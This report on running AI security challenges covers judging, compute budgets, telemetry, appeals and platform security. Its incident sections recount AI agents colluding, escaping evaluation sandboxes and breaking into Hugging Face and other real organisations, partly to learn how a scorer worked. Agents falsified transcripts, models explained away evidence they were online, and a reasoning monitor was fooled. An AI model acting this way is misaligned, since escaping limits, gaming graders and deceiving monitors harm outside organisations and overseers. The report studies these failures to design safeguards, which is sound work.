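The paper gives almost no other results, however. It doesn't report how many failures the public found that specialists had missed, or what the exercises cost. Several of the authors helped to organise the events, so their enthusiasm isn't independent evidence. Broad recruitment may well be worth the money, but the paper doesn't establish that.

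Judging is probably one of the larger costs. NIST plans to use trained assessors to decide whether each attack worked. If 457 people each held ten conversations and an assessor spent five minutes on each conversation, the reading alone would take 381 hours, or about ten working weeks. A contest in nine languages would also need nine sets of judges, who would have to agree on what counts as bias before anyone could compare their results.

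The next organiser could measure the benefit of admitting newcomers quite easily by asking entrants about their experience and languages, counting the failures that only newcomers found, and having experts rate how serious those failures are. If newcomers mostly repeated what specialists had already reported, the organiser could spend the money on more specialists. The organiser would know which people to recruit more of if newcomers found serious new failures.

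### Can an AI system enter?

The rules of recent contests differ completely on this.

| Contest | What entrants may do with AI |
|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | The AI system must do all the work without people |
| 2025 red-teaming challenge | People must write every attack by hand |
| CSAW's hacking contest | Teams can work alongside a model or build an autonomous agent |
| ARIA's Arena | AI agents compete, on either side, and teams can build them however they like |

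Each rule suited what the organiser wanted to learn. DARPA wanted to know what software could do alone, so human help would have spoiled the result. Gray Swan wanted human creativity, and automated tools could have flooded its judges with millions of near-identical attempts.

A ban on AI help is hard to enforce. A person can ask a chatbot for 20 ideas, rewrite the best one and type it in, and the organiser sees only the typing. A ban also makes the contest less realistic, because criminals won't follow it. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's new Arena offers $300,000 for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models, compared with $171,800 in 2025. Larger prizes make breaking the ban more tempting. An organiser could instead run one ranking for people working unaided under supervision, perhaps at a live event, and another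 that allows any kind of help.

Allowing AI entrants also changes the decision about sharing. Boudreau and Lakhani's participants looked at about 34 pieces of code each over two weeks, but an AI agent could read all 99 submissions in minutes and combine the best parts. If entrants' work were visible during the contest, a team that spent a month on a new idea might lose its lead within an hour. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI entrants, so for now an organiser who wants teams to try risky new designs has good reason to keep their work closed until the season ends.

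## What does it take to run a challenge?

To run a challenge, a funder has to appoint an operator, build the platform, rehearse, hold the contest, settle disputes and publish the results. The company Kudu Dynamics organised the AI Cyber Challenge for DARPA. More than 100 organisations worked on it over two years, according to Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI collaborated on it, along with the Linux Foundation and the security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON.

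### Appointing an operator

In March 2026, ARIA asked for one partner to help design the Arena, then build and maintain it. It expected to pay about £10 million over three years, including VAT, or about £3.3 million a year. The three-year total is more than the initial prize pool. The first contract would last 12 months, and ARIA could extend it if the partner did well.

| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
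| Choosing the challenges and governing the programme | ARIA |
| Designing particular challenges | Sometimes outside specialists |
| Building and running the platform, and putting challenges on it | The partner |
| Giving opinions on safety and rule changes | An independent committee |

Because ARIA chooses the challenges, the partner can't save itself work by picking easy ones. But the choice also depends on what the engineers can test. DARPA's organisers, for example, had to exclude five projects from the scoring because their platform couldn't test them. ARIA should therefore ask the engineers what they can measure before it settles on a challenge. Its request already involves the partner in designing challenges and scoring.

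ARIA planned to pay in arrears for the partner's time and materials. If the work takes longer than expected, ARIA pays more, but the partner can abandon a bad design without renegotiating a fixed price. ARIA might also add payments based on how much people use the Arena, but these would give the partner a reason to favour quick, popular challenges over slow ones. A bonus for keeping the platform running, or for settling appeals within a week, would be safer.

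Applicants had to write only two pages at first. ARIA asked for their views on the main trade-offs and "What you think we're doing wrong". It had also paid for short research projects between December 2025 and February 2026, some on the Arena's design, so it could hear criticism before it signed a large contract.

### The timetable

The plan in March left very little time.

| Stage | Date in 2026 |
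|---|---|
| Deadline for two-page proposals | 14 April |
| Last invitations to write a detailed proposal | 30 April |
| Prototype | May and June |
| Testing with real users | July to September |
| Launch | October |

An applicant invited on 30 April would have had two weeks to write the detailed proposal. ARIA then allowed up to six weeks to sign the contract after choosing a partner. Even if ARIA chose on the day the proposal arrived, the two sides might not have signed until 25 June, five days before the end of the prototype stage. ARIA could have moved faster than its deadlines, but one difficult negotiation would have used up the whole stage. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), a notice advertising the contract, gave an even earlier launch date, in the third quarter of the year.

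ARIA now expects the Arena to open in early 2027 instead of October 2026, a delay of at least three months. Its programme page gives no reason for the delay. ARIA had asked for one partner but is building the Arena with three: Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design.

With three organisations involved, the contract should specify who gets the Arena working again when nobody knows whose part has failed. If a payment machine stops, for example, its builders and the software engineers may blame each other's work.

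The delay could also make the first renewal harder to judge. If the 12-month contract began in July 2026 and the Arena opened in February 2027, ARIA would have seen only five months of live competition when the contract ended.

### How much computing should entrants get?

Each of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge could spend $135,000 on cloud computing and language models, for a total of $945,000. Together they spent 38% of the total, and no team used up its allowance for either.

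| Team | Cloud | Models | Share of allowance used | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | 77% | 3.80 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | 29% | 5.54 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | 24% | 6.63 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | 56% | 2.04 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | 43% | 2.35 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | 29% | 2.64 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | 6% | 1.25 |

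Several systems spent little because they broke down partway through, so it doesn't follow that DARPA could have offered only 38% as much. Team Atlanta's winning system kept working in all seven phases and used 87% of its cloud money. The smaller allowance would have been about $51,000, half of what Team Atlanta spent.

Zhang and colleagues found that teams that spent more on models ranked higher, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain out of order. Using models more may have earned teams more points, but crashes would produce much the same pattern, because a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring.

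In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA gave teams generous computing resources so that a shortage wouldn't limit what they tried. The contest had no track with limited resources, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add one to find out what a volunteer programmer could afford to run.

Ranking teams by points per dollar would be a poor method because it would reward stopping early. A system could prove one flaw, earn 2 points, spend $100 and stop. It would score 20 points per $1,000, three times as many as Theori, the most efficient finalist. A fixed spending limit gives teams no reason to stop early.

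A limit of $5,000 per team for the whole contest would allow about $94 for each of the 53 projects, compared with the $1,950 that Team Atlanta spent on average. The organiser could cover seven teams for $35,000, or all 42 original entrants for $210,000.

An organiser can also limit computing directly. One track of CAR-bench, a contest for AI agents, lets an agent make up to five model calls in a row for each step the baseline agent takes, and use an average of up to 500,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) per task. Calls made at the same time don't count towards the limit of five, so without the token limit a team could make a thousand at once.

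The organisers of AI Village's *HalCTF*, a hacking contest for AI agents at DEF CON 34, went further and ran every entrant's AI reasoning on one central service, so a team with a laptop could compete with a team that owned expensive chips. The drawbacks are that teams can't gain anything by training a better model, and one fault in the service can stop everybody.

ARIA won't guarantee equal computing resources in the Arena, but says it might offer outside services or credit for hosting agents. Giving 200 agents £1,000 of credit each quarter would cost £800,000 a year, almost a quarter of the operator's average annual budget. The credit would let small teams take part, but rich teams could still add their own money.

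For the Arena, helping poorer teams to enter is probably more useful than ensuring that all teams have equal resources, because agents in a real economy will also have unequal resources. But readers of the results need to know what each agent spent. Since agents will run on their owners' computers, ARIA would have to rely on the owners to report this, and could perhaps check the prizewinners' reports against their bills.

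### Rehearsals

In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers ran every entry in a restricted environment called a sandbox. In the final, with seven teams to support instead of 42, they let each team set up and manage its own servers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This gave teams more freedom in their designs but made them responsible for keeping a large computer system running for 143 hours.

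The organisers held three unscored rounds to prepare the teams, using a separate set of software projects and conditions like those of the final. The rounds also let the organisers test their own procedures.

Several problems remained after the rehearsals. A flaw in systemd, a program that starts and manages services on Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run of an input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so they would have accepted this one as proof of the flaw, but systems that ran it only once got no crash and discarded it. PDFBox came with its own copy of a testing tool, which replaced the version that teams had installed.

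An organiser can prevent the first kind of problem by giving teams the exact program that will check their work. The second kind is harder to anticipate, so a rehearsal should include the strangest and largest software the organiser can find, even if most of the software in the final will be ordinary.

Short rehearsals can also miss faults that appear in a longer final. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of breaking down in any hour. The fault has a 30% chance of appearing at least once in three 12-hour rehearsals, and a 76% chance in a 143-hour final. One full-length rehearsal would have cost DARPA roughly as much in computing as the final did, about $356,000, plus the cost of preparing more test projects. Running a few tasks for the full 143 hours would cost less and still reveal a disk that slowly fills up.

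Organisers also need to test their platform with the largest entry their rules allow. E2LMC, a contest to design tests for language models, permits up to 15,000 questions per entry in its *Competition Rules*. The organisers checked their platform with their own entry, adapted from a well-known test with 14,042 questions.

Rehearsal can take almost no extra work to provide when people enter a contest by typing into a website. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* rules mention "practice" successes that newcomers had scored in earlier contests that had already ended. Leaving an old contest open lets people learn how the site works without seeing the new tasks early.

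ARIA planned three months of testing with real users and said it would value iteration over stability during that time. This is a good way to find faults, but ARIA should stop making changes a few weeks before the platform opens, so that teams compete on the same version they rehearsed on.

### What to record

After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues couldn't be sure why several systems had failed, even with access to the organisers' whole database. The organisers had designed their telemetry (the data that systems send back while they run) mainly for live monitoring and scoring.

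Team Atlanta's failure on POI is an example. Its system sent only "heartbeats", brief signals that it was still switched on, which did not show what it was doing or where it had gone wrong. Theori's records were more helpful. They showed that its system was still spending money on models for first-phase projects during the third phase, so it had probably failed to clean up finished jobs.

Zhang and colleagues recommend recording each system's intermediate results and decisions, and the state of its computers. In practice, an organiser might ask for the following.

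| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the entry | Did the team change something between rounds? |
| Start and end of each task | Did the system fail at the task or never begin it? |
| Free memory and disk space | Did the computer run out of room? |
| Every model call and its cost | Did the model stop replying, or did the money run out? |
| Rejected answers as well as submitted ones | Did the system find the answer and discard it? |

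Teams may refuse to upload all this during a contest, since it would reveal their methods. They could encrypt the records, upload them as the contest runs and give the organiser the key afterwards. The organiser would then have a complete record that nobody could have edited after seeing the results.

ARIA will need more than transcripts for the same reason. Its platform will record the messages between agents, but the agents will run elsewhere. If one stops answering, the transcript won't show whether that agent crashed, ran out of credit or chose not to deal with another agent that seemed suspicious.

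A crash can even make an agent look more secure, because an offline agent can't leak anything. Suppose an agent breaks its policy in 20% of the sessions it takes part in, but is offline for half of all sessions. If the organiser counts every session, the agent's measured failure rate falls to 10%. ARIA could avoid this by calculating security only from sessions in which the agent was working, and reporting separately how often it was offline.

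### Baseline entries

An organiser's own baseline entry gives a fixed point for comparing scores and can help locate faults during the contest. If the baseline keeps working while three teams' entries fail, the fault is more likely to be in those teams' systems than in the platform.

The computing for a baseline can be very cheap. When Zhang and colleagues tried simple methods on the final's 63 flaws, language-model calls cost $222 for a small repair agent and $120 for Claude Code. Ordinary fuzzing took 8,906 hours of processor time over three runs, or about $445 at an assumed five cents an hour. A baseline with fuzzing and the small repair agent would therefore have cost less than $700 in computing.

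Turning these laboratory methods into an entry would take much more work. A real baseline would have to find the flaws, pass them to the repair agent and keep working for six days. Several finalists couldn't do this reliably, even with two years to prepare. But an organiser who attempts it will run into the same problems as the entrants and can fix some of them before the contest.

The organiser should publish the baseline's code and make it ineligible for prizes. Otherwise teams may suspect that it benefits from inside knowledge of the tasks.

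### Changing the rules

Rules usually need some changes, because entrants read them more carefully than the people who wrote them did. The organiser should at least make every change easy to find. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) for its Triage Challenge, a contest about assessing casualties, shows significant changes in blue. Schwartz and colleagues' *Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) for NIST's exercise begins with a dated list of changes. One change, made 15 days after the first version, required every application to go through all three levels of testing.

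A scoring change can be unfair even if participants know about it. Suppose a repair is worth 6 points and a proof 2. Halfway through the challenge, the organiser decides repairs are worth too much and cuts them to 4.

| Team | Repairs | Proofs | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 6 | 15 | 66 | 54 |

If an organiser changes the scoring values during a challenge and Team B overtakes Team A as a result, the organiser has in effect chosen the winner after seeing the scores, even though the new values may be better. Team A may also have spent months on repairs because the old rules rewarded them.

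An organiser should therefore save changes to how much work is worth for the next season, but correct errors immediately. For example, if the grader rejects valid proofs, the organiser should fix it and rescore everybody's earlier work, including that of teams who didn't complain.

Some organisers keep much more freedom to change the terms. For a 2025 preview contest, ARC Prize (2025) reserved the right to change the prize terms at any time to reflect the "spirit of the prize". This lets an organiser deal with unforeseen loopholes, but entrants have to trust it not to change the terms just because it dislikes the result. That may be acceptable for a short contest with modest prizes, but a team deciding whether to spend £100,000 on an agent would want firmer terms.

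Even reasonable rule changes wear people out. Zhang and colleagues mention evolving rules and rapid advances in AI as sources of pressure on teams that already risked burnout after two years of work.

ARIA's planned safety committee is advisory, so it may give an opinion on rule changes, but ARIA would still make the decision. Publishing the committee's opinion alongside each change would make it harder for ARIA to ignore that opinion without a good reason.

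### Who hears appeals?

A team that disagrees with the grader needs someone else to review its work. In the 2025 red-teaming challenge, human experts did this. Under the rules of another Gray Swan contest, the *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, attacks that the AI judge had accepted were also subject to manual review.

The mobile-phone industry body GSMA used human judges from the start in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. Three randomly assigned judges reviewed each submission, which counted if two of them approved it. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But the extra judges don't help if all three misunderstand the rule in the same way.

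Panels need a lot of people. The GSMA planned 25-minute sessions with 20 to 30 participants. If 25 people each submitted four tasks in a session, and each submission was read three times, the judges would have 300 readings. At two minutes each, that is ten hours of work, so the contest would need 24 judges to finish within the session. A large online challenge can't staff panels for every attempt, but it could use them for appeals alone.

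The organiser would also need to limit appeals. In professional tennis, a player traditionally had a few challenges per set and lost one only when the umpire had been right. If each of 2,000 red-teamers could lose two appeals, and each member of a three-person panel spent five minutes on each appeal, the failed appeals would take at most 1,000 person-hours to read. Most people would use fewer than two, and the organiser would still correct serious mistakes.

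ARIA doesn't name an appeals body in its request for proposals. If the partner heard appeals, it would be judging its own software. ARIA would be more independent, but it chooses the challenges and may find it hard to admit that one of them was badly written. A panel of outside experts would be better, with a non-voting engineer from the partner to explain what happened. The panel should publish its reasons so that the next team with the same complaint knows the answer.

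### Work after the prizes

The operator's work continues after somebody wins. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct flaws that the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had found and nobody had planted, 12 of which the finalists repaired. (DARPA had announced 18 such flaws.) The flaws were in ten pieces of software that people use, so Kudu Dynamics and two partner organisations had to contact each program's maintainers, send them the proof and advise them on repairs. The three organisations keep the details private until a repair is out or 90 days have passed. This work began soon after the final in August 2025 and was still going on when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026.

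Researchers also need help with the results. Kudu Dynamics met Zhang and colleagues every week and updated the data as their questions changed. A funder should therefore agree in the first contract to pay for several months of the operator's time after the final. Otherwise the people who understand the data may have moved to another project by the time anybody asks for it.

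## How is the platform protected from its own entrants?

A security challenge attracts people who are good at breaking into computers and offers them money for a high score. Some entrants will find it easier to break into the computer that holds the scores than to earn one. ARIA expects the Arena to "attract adversarial behavior by design". It asked applicants for the operator's contract to plan for four threats in particular: agents that escape from their test environment, fake identities on the leaderboard, theft of other entrants' strategies or code, and denial of service, which means overloading a system until it stops working.

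### The four threats

The usual defence against escape is to run each agent in its own sandbox with no internet access, and to put a second, independent barrier around the sandbox in case it has a flaw. This works for a self-contained puzzle, but agents in the Arena's economy have to deal with outsiders, so ARIA can't seal them in completely. It could allow connections only to approved services, but a team with an unusual new tool would then have to wait for approval.

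ARIA avoids part of the problem by having agents run on their owners' computers, so they have no platform sandbox to escape from. But ARIA can't monitor those computers or switch them off, and can only disconnect an agent from the Arena. ARIA also wants to make it easy for outsiders to add new challenges. The code for those challenges would run on the platform, so the operator would have to review and isolate it as carefully as any entrant's code.

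Security researchers call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. If an agent has a 5% chance of winning a prize by luck, entering it under 20 names raises the chance of at least one win to 64%. Fake entrants can also lose on purpose. If red teams earn £500 for each agent they break, somebody could enter ten weak agents, break them all and collect £5,000.

Checking everybody's identity would prevent most fake accounts, but it would put off people who prefer to stay anonymous and exclude some who lack the right documents. ARIA could let people compete under any name and check who they are before it pays them. Fake accounts could still distort the rankings, so ARIA should also choose opponents at random. If ten of 200 agents belong to the same person, that person's red team would meet them in only about 5% of its sessions.

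To prevent theft, an organiser can keep entrants' files separate, give each entrant its own password and avoid storing code it doesn't need. But without the code, the organiser can't check for cheating or rerun an entry. Transcripts also reveal strategies, but withholding them until the end of a season slows down researchers and newer teams who could learn from them. The organiser also has to define theft in the rules. The Arena might want to test whether an agent can persuade a rival's agent to reveal the lowest price it would accept, but not whether it can copy that price from the platform's database.

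Limiting each agent's request rate helps protect the platform against denial of service. If a platform can handle 1,000 requests a second and 200 agents share them equally, each gets five. An honest agent that briefly needs 20 will have to wait. Someone with ten fake accounts gets 50, so the limits depend on reliable identity checks. A team in first place might also gain from an outage in the final hour. The organiser can remove that incentive by rerunning the sessions it interrupted.

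### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real organisations' computers on several occasions. The largest case began during a routine OpenAI evaluation of several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of its normal safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but their sandboxes all had access to an internal service that supplied software and could reach the internet. The agents used this service to exchange messages and then, through previously unknown flaws, to get online.

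Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe several earlier warnings.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp how important this was |
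| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage of the shared service, and signs that agents had taken control of it | Took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the service's credentials | Stopped the evaluation and investigated |

The agents found a new way out on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led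 it to act sooner.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

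They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer, the program that would grade their work, operated, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. These agents had already worked out what answer to submit, but believed the scorer would reject it if they hadn't found it in the intended way. They hoped material on Hugging Face would show how the scorer decided.

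OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but it agrees that worries about the scorer led many of them to continue. The agents had read a public description of ExploitGym, but OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the answer, so their worries were mistaken and attacking Hugging Face couldn't have raised their scores.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

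OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, restricted access to the main model involved and removed the shared service from that research environment. It now also monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. If the monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this incident, and a new one would be harder to catch.

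### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It told those organisations on 27 July.

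The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open without either of them knowing. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

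The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months and which its first review had missed.

Such incidents are easy to miss because they are rare. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

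Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, but it later concluded that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the worst incident with clearer evidence, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Even so, Anthropic thinks a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

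Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta had also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular replied that this wasn't a "sandbox escape", which seems fair, since the test environment already allowed outside access. But it declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected, and the findings it published later gave no total number of incidents.

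ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* attributes every incident known at the time to Irregular's environment, but ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

After these incidents, Anthropic set new rules for outside evaluators, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Evaluators must normally run cybersecurity tests without internet access and confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They must also check that each task has a solution, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor the model throughout. Anthropic wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

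### How much of this applies to an open challenge?

The simplest lesson is to remove impossible tasks and explain the scorer accurately. An accurate explanation wouldn't have made OpenAI's agents honest, but they would probably have submitted the answers they already had, giving OpenAI some false scores, and stopped without breaking into Hugging Face.

An organiser also shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Even logs that teams upload during a contest could contain false entries that an agent wrote while it worked. ARIA should keep the Arena's record of messages and payments where no agent can change it.

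Monitoring needs similar care. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reviews models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A separate system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

The Arena differs from OpenAI's case in several ways, some of which favour ARIA. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on its own computers, with reduced safeguards and instructions to hack. An Arena entrant who uses a commercial model will usually get it with safeguards on. OpenAI found that its normal product settings could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

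But the AI companies knew who was running every agent, could read the agents' reasoning and could shut them down. ARIA may know little more about an entrant than an email address. Entrants can also use open models without safeguards. Some may set out to attack the platform, whereas the companies' agents attacked while trying to finish an assigned task. A £1 million prize also gives entrants a motive that the companies' staff did not have in any of the evaluations.

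A test by the UK AI Security Institute may be a better guide to an economy in which agents deal with real businesses. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model took unauthorised actions online but didn't escape its sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. When agents need the internet for their work, an organiser has to rely more on setting clear limits and stopping agents that cross them.

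### Who is responsible when an agent goes too far?

Entrants need to know the authorised scope, meaning which systems they may attack, by what means and when. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents defined it. One model attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name, assuming it was part of the exercise.

A safe harbour is a promise by a system's owner not to take legal action against researchers who test it in good faith and follow the rules. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, so entrants have good reason to want written permission. ARIA can authorise attacks on the Arena's own systems, but not on those of a payment company or shop. Entrants who use a commercial AI model to attack may also need permission from its supplier.

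Good faith is harder to judge when the attacker is an agent, because it may leave the authorised scope while its owner is asleep, even if the owner has followed every rule. ARIA could protect owners who had told their agent to stay within scope, were able to switch it off remotely, and reported the incident within a day of learning about it. An owner who ignored a warning because the agent was winning shouldn't get the same protection.

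To protect the operator, ARIA says in its request for proposals that it is willing to explore sharing liability, or a safe harbour, for harm from entrants' attacks, rule-breaking or malicious code. It warns that this may not be possible in every case.

Suppose an entrant's agent does £2 million of damage to an outside company. An operator that had to pay for all of it might refuse to run ambitious challenges. If ARIA paid for everything, the operator would have less reason to spend money on security. ARIA could make the operator pay the first £200,000, which would be enough to give it a reason to spend money on security but not enough to bankrupt it.

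ARIA's offer covers malicious code that runs "within the intended scope of the Arena's challenges". An agent that escapes and attacks a bank is presumably outside that scope, so the operator could be left unprotected in the most expensive case. The contract should state whether the operator is covered in that case, and name one organisation to check the barriers before each session. Anthropic decided to make its repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a good approach for engineers but doesn't determine who is legally liable to a victim.

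### Who can stop a session?

ARIA's proposed Safety Oversight Committee, an advisory body, would also consider how the Arena discloses flaws. Disclosure questions and rule changes can usually wait for a meeting. But on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a run, and a committee that met monthly could not have helped them.

ARIA therefore also needs somebody on duty who can stop a session immediately, and somebody else who must agree before it restarts. A false alarm would annoy entrants, but the organiser could rerun the session. Without a second approval, the people under most pressure to keep to the timetable might restart a session before they understood what went wrong.

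The committee could be more useful after an incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The Decoder also reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say their text points out every removal that was important to their conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. ARIA should write similar access into the entry rules, since an entrant with something to hide is unlikely to agree to it after entering.

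### Reporting real flaws

A contest can also uncover flaws in software that people outside the contest use. The organiser has to tell whoever can fix them, and sometimes warn others too.

| Where the flaw is | Who repairs it | Who else needs a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One entrant's agent | Its owner | Anyone else using the same code |
| A free basic agent funded by ARIA | The team that built it | Every entrant who uses it |
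| A commercial model or open-source program | Its developer or maintainers | Users, once they can protect themselves |
| The Arena's platform | The operator | Entrants whose data it exposed |

The organiser should first confirm the flaw, then privately send the developer enough information to reproduce it. The two should also agree a publication date. ARIA usually waits 60 days before publication, so its embargoes would have to run longer than that to match the 90 days that maintainers got after the AI Cyber Challenge.

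The next step is to report the flaw to the software's maker, and OpenAI offers a good example. On 6 July, the day after it found evidence that agents had taken control of its shared service, it reported the first serious flaw to JFrog, which makes the service's software. It later worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and check that the repairs worked.

The organiser also has to make sure users hear about the repair. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes flaws that let attackers steal passwords and similar secrets through the companies' AI agents. Anthropic paid the researcher $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, but none published a warning, so people still using older versions had no way of knowing they were at risk.

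Prizes can discourage entrants from reporting a flaw promptly. If 50 teams use the same basic agent and each successful attack earns £500, a red team that finds a flaw in the agent could make £25,000 by keeping quiet and attacking them all. Reporting the flaw for a £10,000 reward would leave the red team £15,000 worse off. ARIA could pay the red team the full £25,000 as soon as it proves the flaw exists, and give the 50 teams time to install a fix before the flaw counts against their security scores.

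## Do challenges leave lasting research behind?

A challenge can leave behind repaired software, researchers who stay in the field, and new techniques, tools and test data that other people reuse. Most of this appears after the organiser has paid the prizes, so a funder has to check for lasting results a year or two later and ask how much would have happened without the contest.

The AI Cyber Challenge's effect on later research is hard to establish because it ran while language models were quickly getting better at programming. Google DeepMind's CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark, which also use language models to repair software flaws, appeared soon after it. Neither company needed DARPA's prize money, so tools like these would probably have arrived anyway, but both companies had supported the challenge and may have learnt from it. A clearer difference is that anyone can read the finalists'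 code, whereas the companies' systems are proprietary, as Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*.

A contest may also only make a tool available sooner. If an open-source tool saves its users $2 million a year and would have appeared a year later without a prize, the contest has contributed $2 million, however long people keep using the tool.

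A funder could get better evidence by comparing the later work of teams just above and just below a cut-off. The last few semifinalists to qualify for DARPA's final were probably similar to the first few to miss out, before DARPA gave each qualifier $2 million. But with so few teams on each side, only a very large difference in their later work would be convincing.

### Flaws in real software

Zhang and colleagues counted 25 previously unknown flaws, 12 of which were patched. If those flaws were all that DARPA got for its $29.5 million in prizes, each one cost almost $1.2 million.

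Not all of the flaws turned out to matter. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit, helped report them to maintainers, and *Hack to the Future*, by OSTIF's Woeste, describes the results. The company Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, two more than Zhang and colleagues count, perhaps because the two groups treated duplicates differently. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the issues. Others were outside a project's threat model, its statement of which attacks it tries to prevent. For example, Apache POI's maintainers tell users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so they don't consider such exceptions security flaws.

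Some projects had fixed the bugs before anyone reported them. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had shared their fuzzing harnesses with the projects, and the harnesses found the same bugs while Ada Logics was still checking them. A count of the systems' own patches omits these repairs, even though a harness can keep finding bugs for years.

### What happened to the finalists' systems?

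All seven teams published their code, and DARPA offered another $1.4 million for integrating the systems into software used in critical infrastructure. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half a year after the final, the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams".

They found three obstacles. First, the systems were built for the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and about 46 terabytes of storage. Second, every team had written its own software for routine jobs, such as tracking spending on language models, and would have to keep it up to date. Third, nobody could easily combine one team's method of finding flaws with another's method of repairing them.

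"Largely unusable" is a little harsh. Chin and colleagues' own comparison shows that three teams had released versions that run on one machine, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system that way. Three teams had done neither, including Team Atlanta, whose system several of the researchers behind the comparison had worked on.

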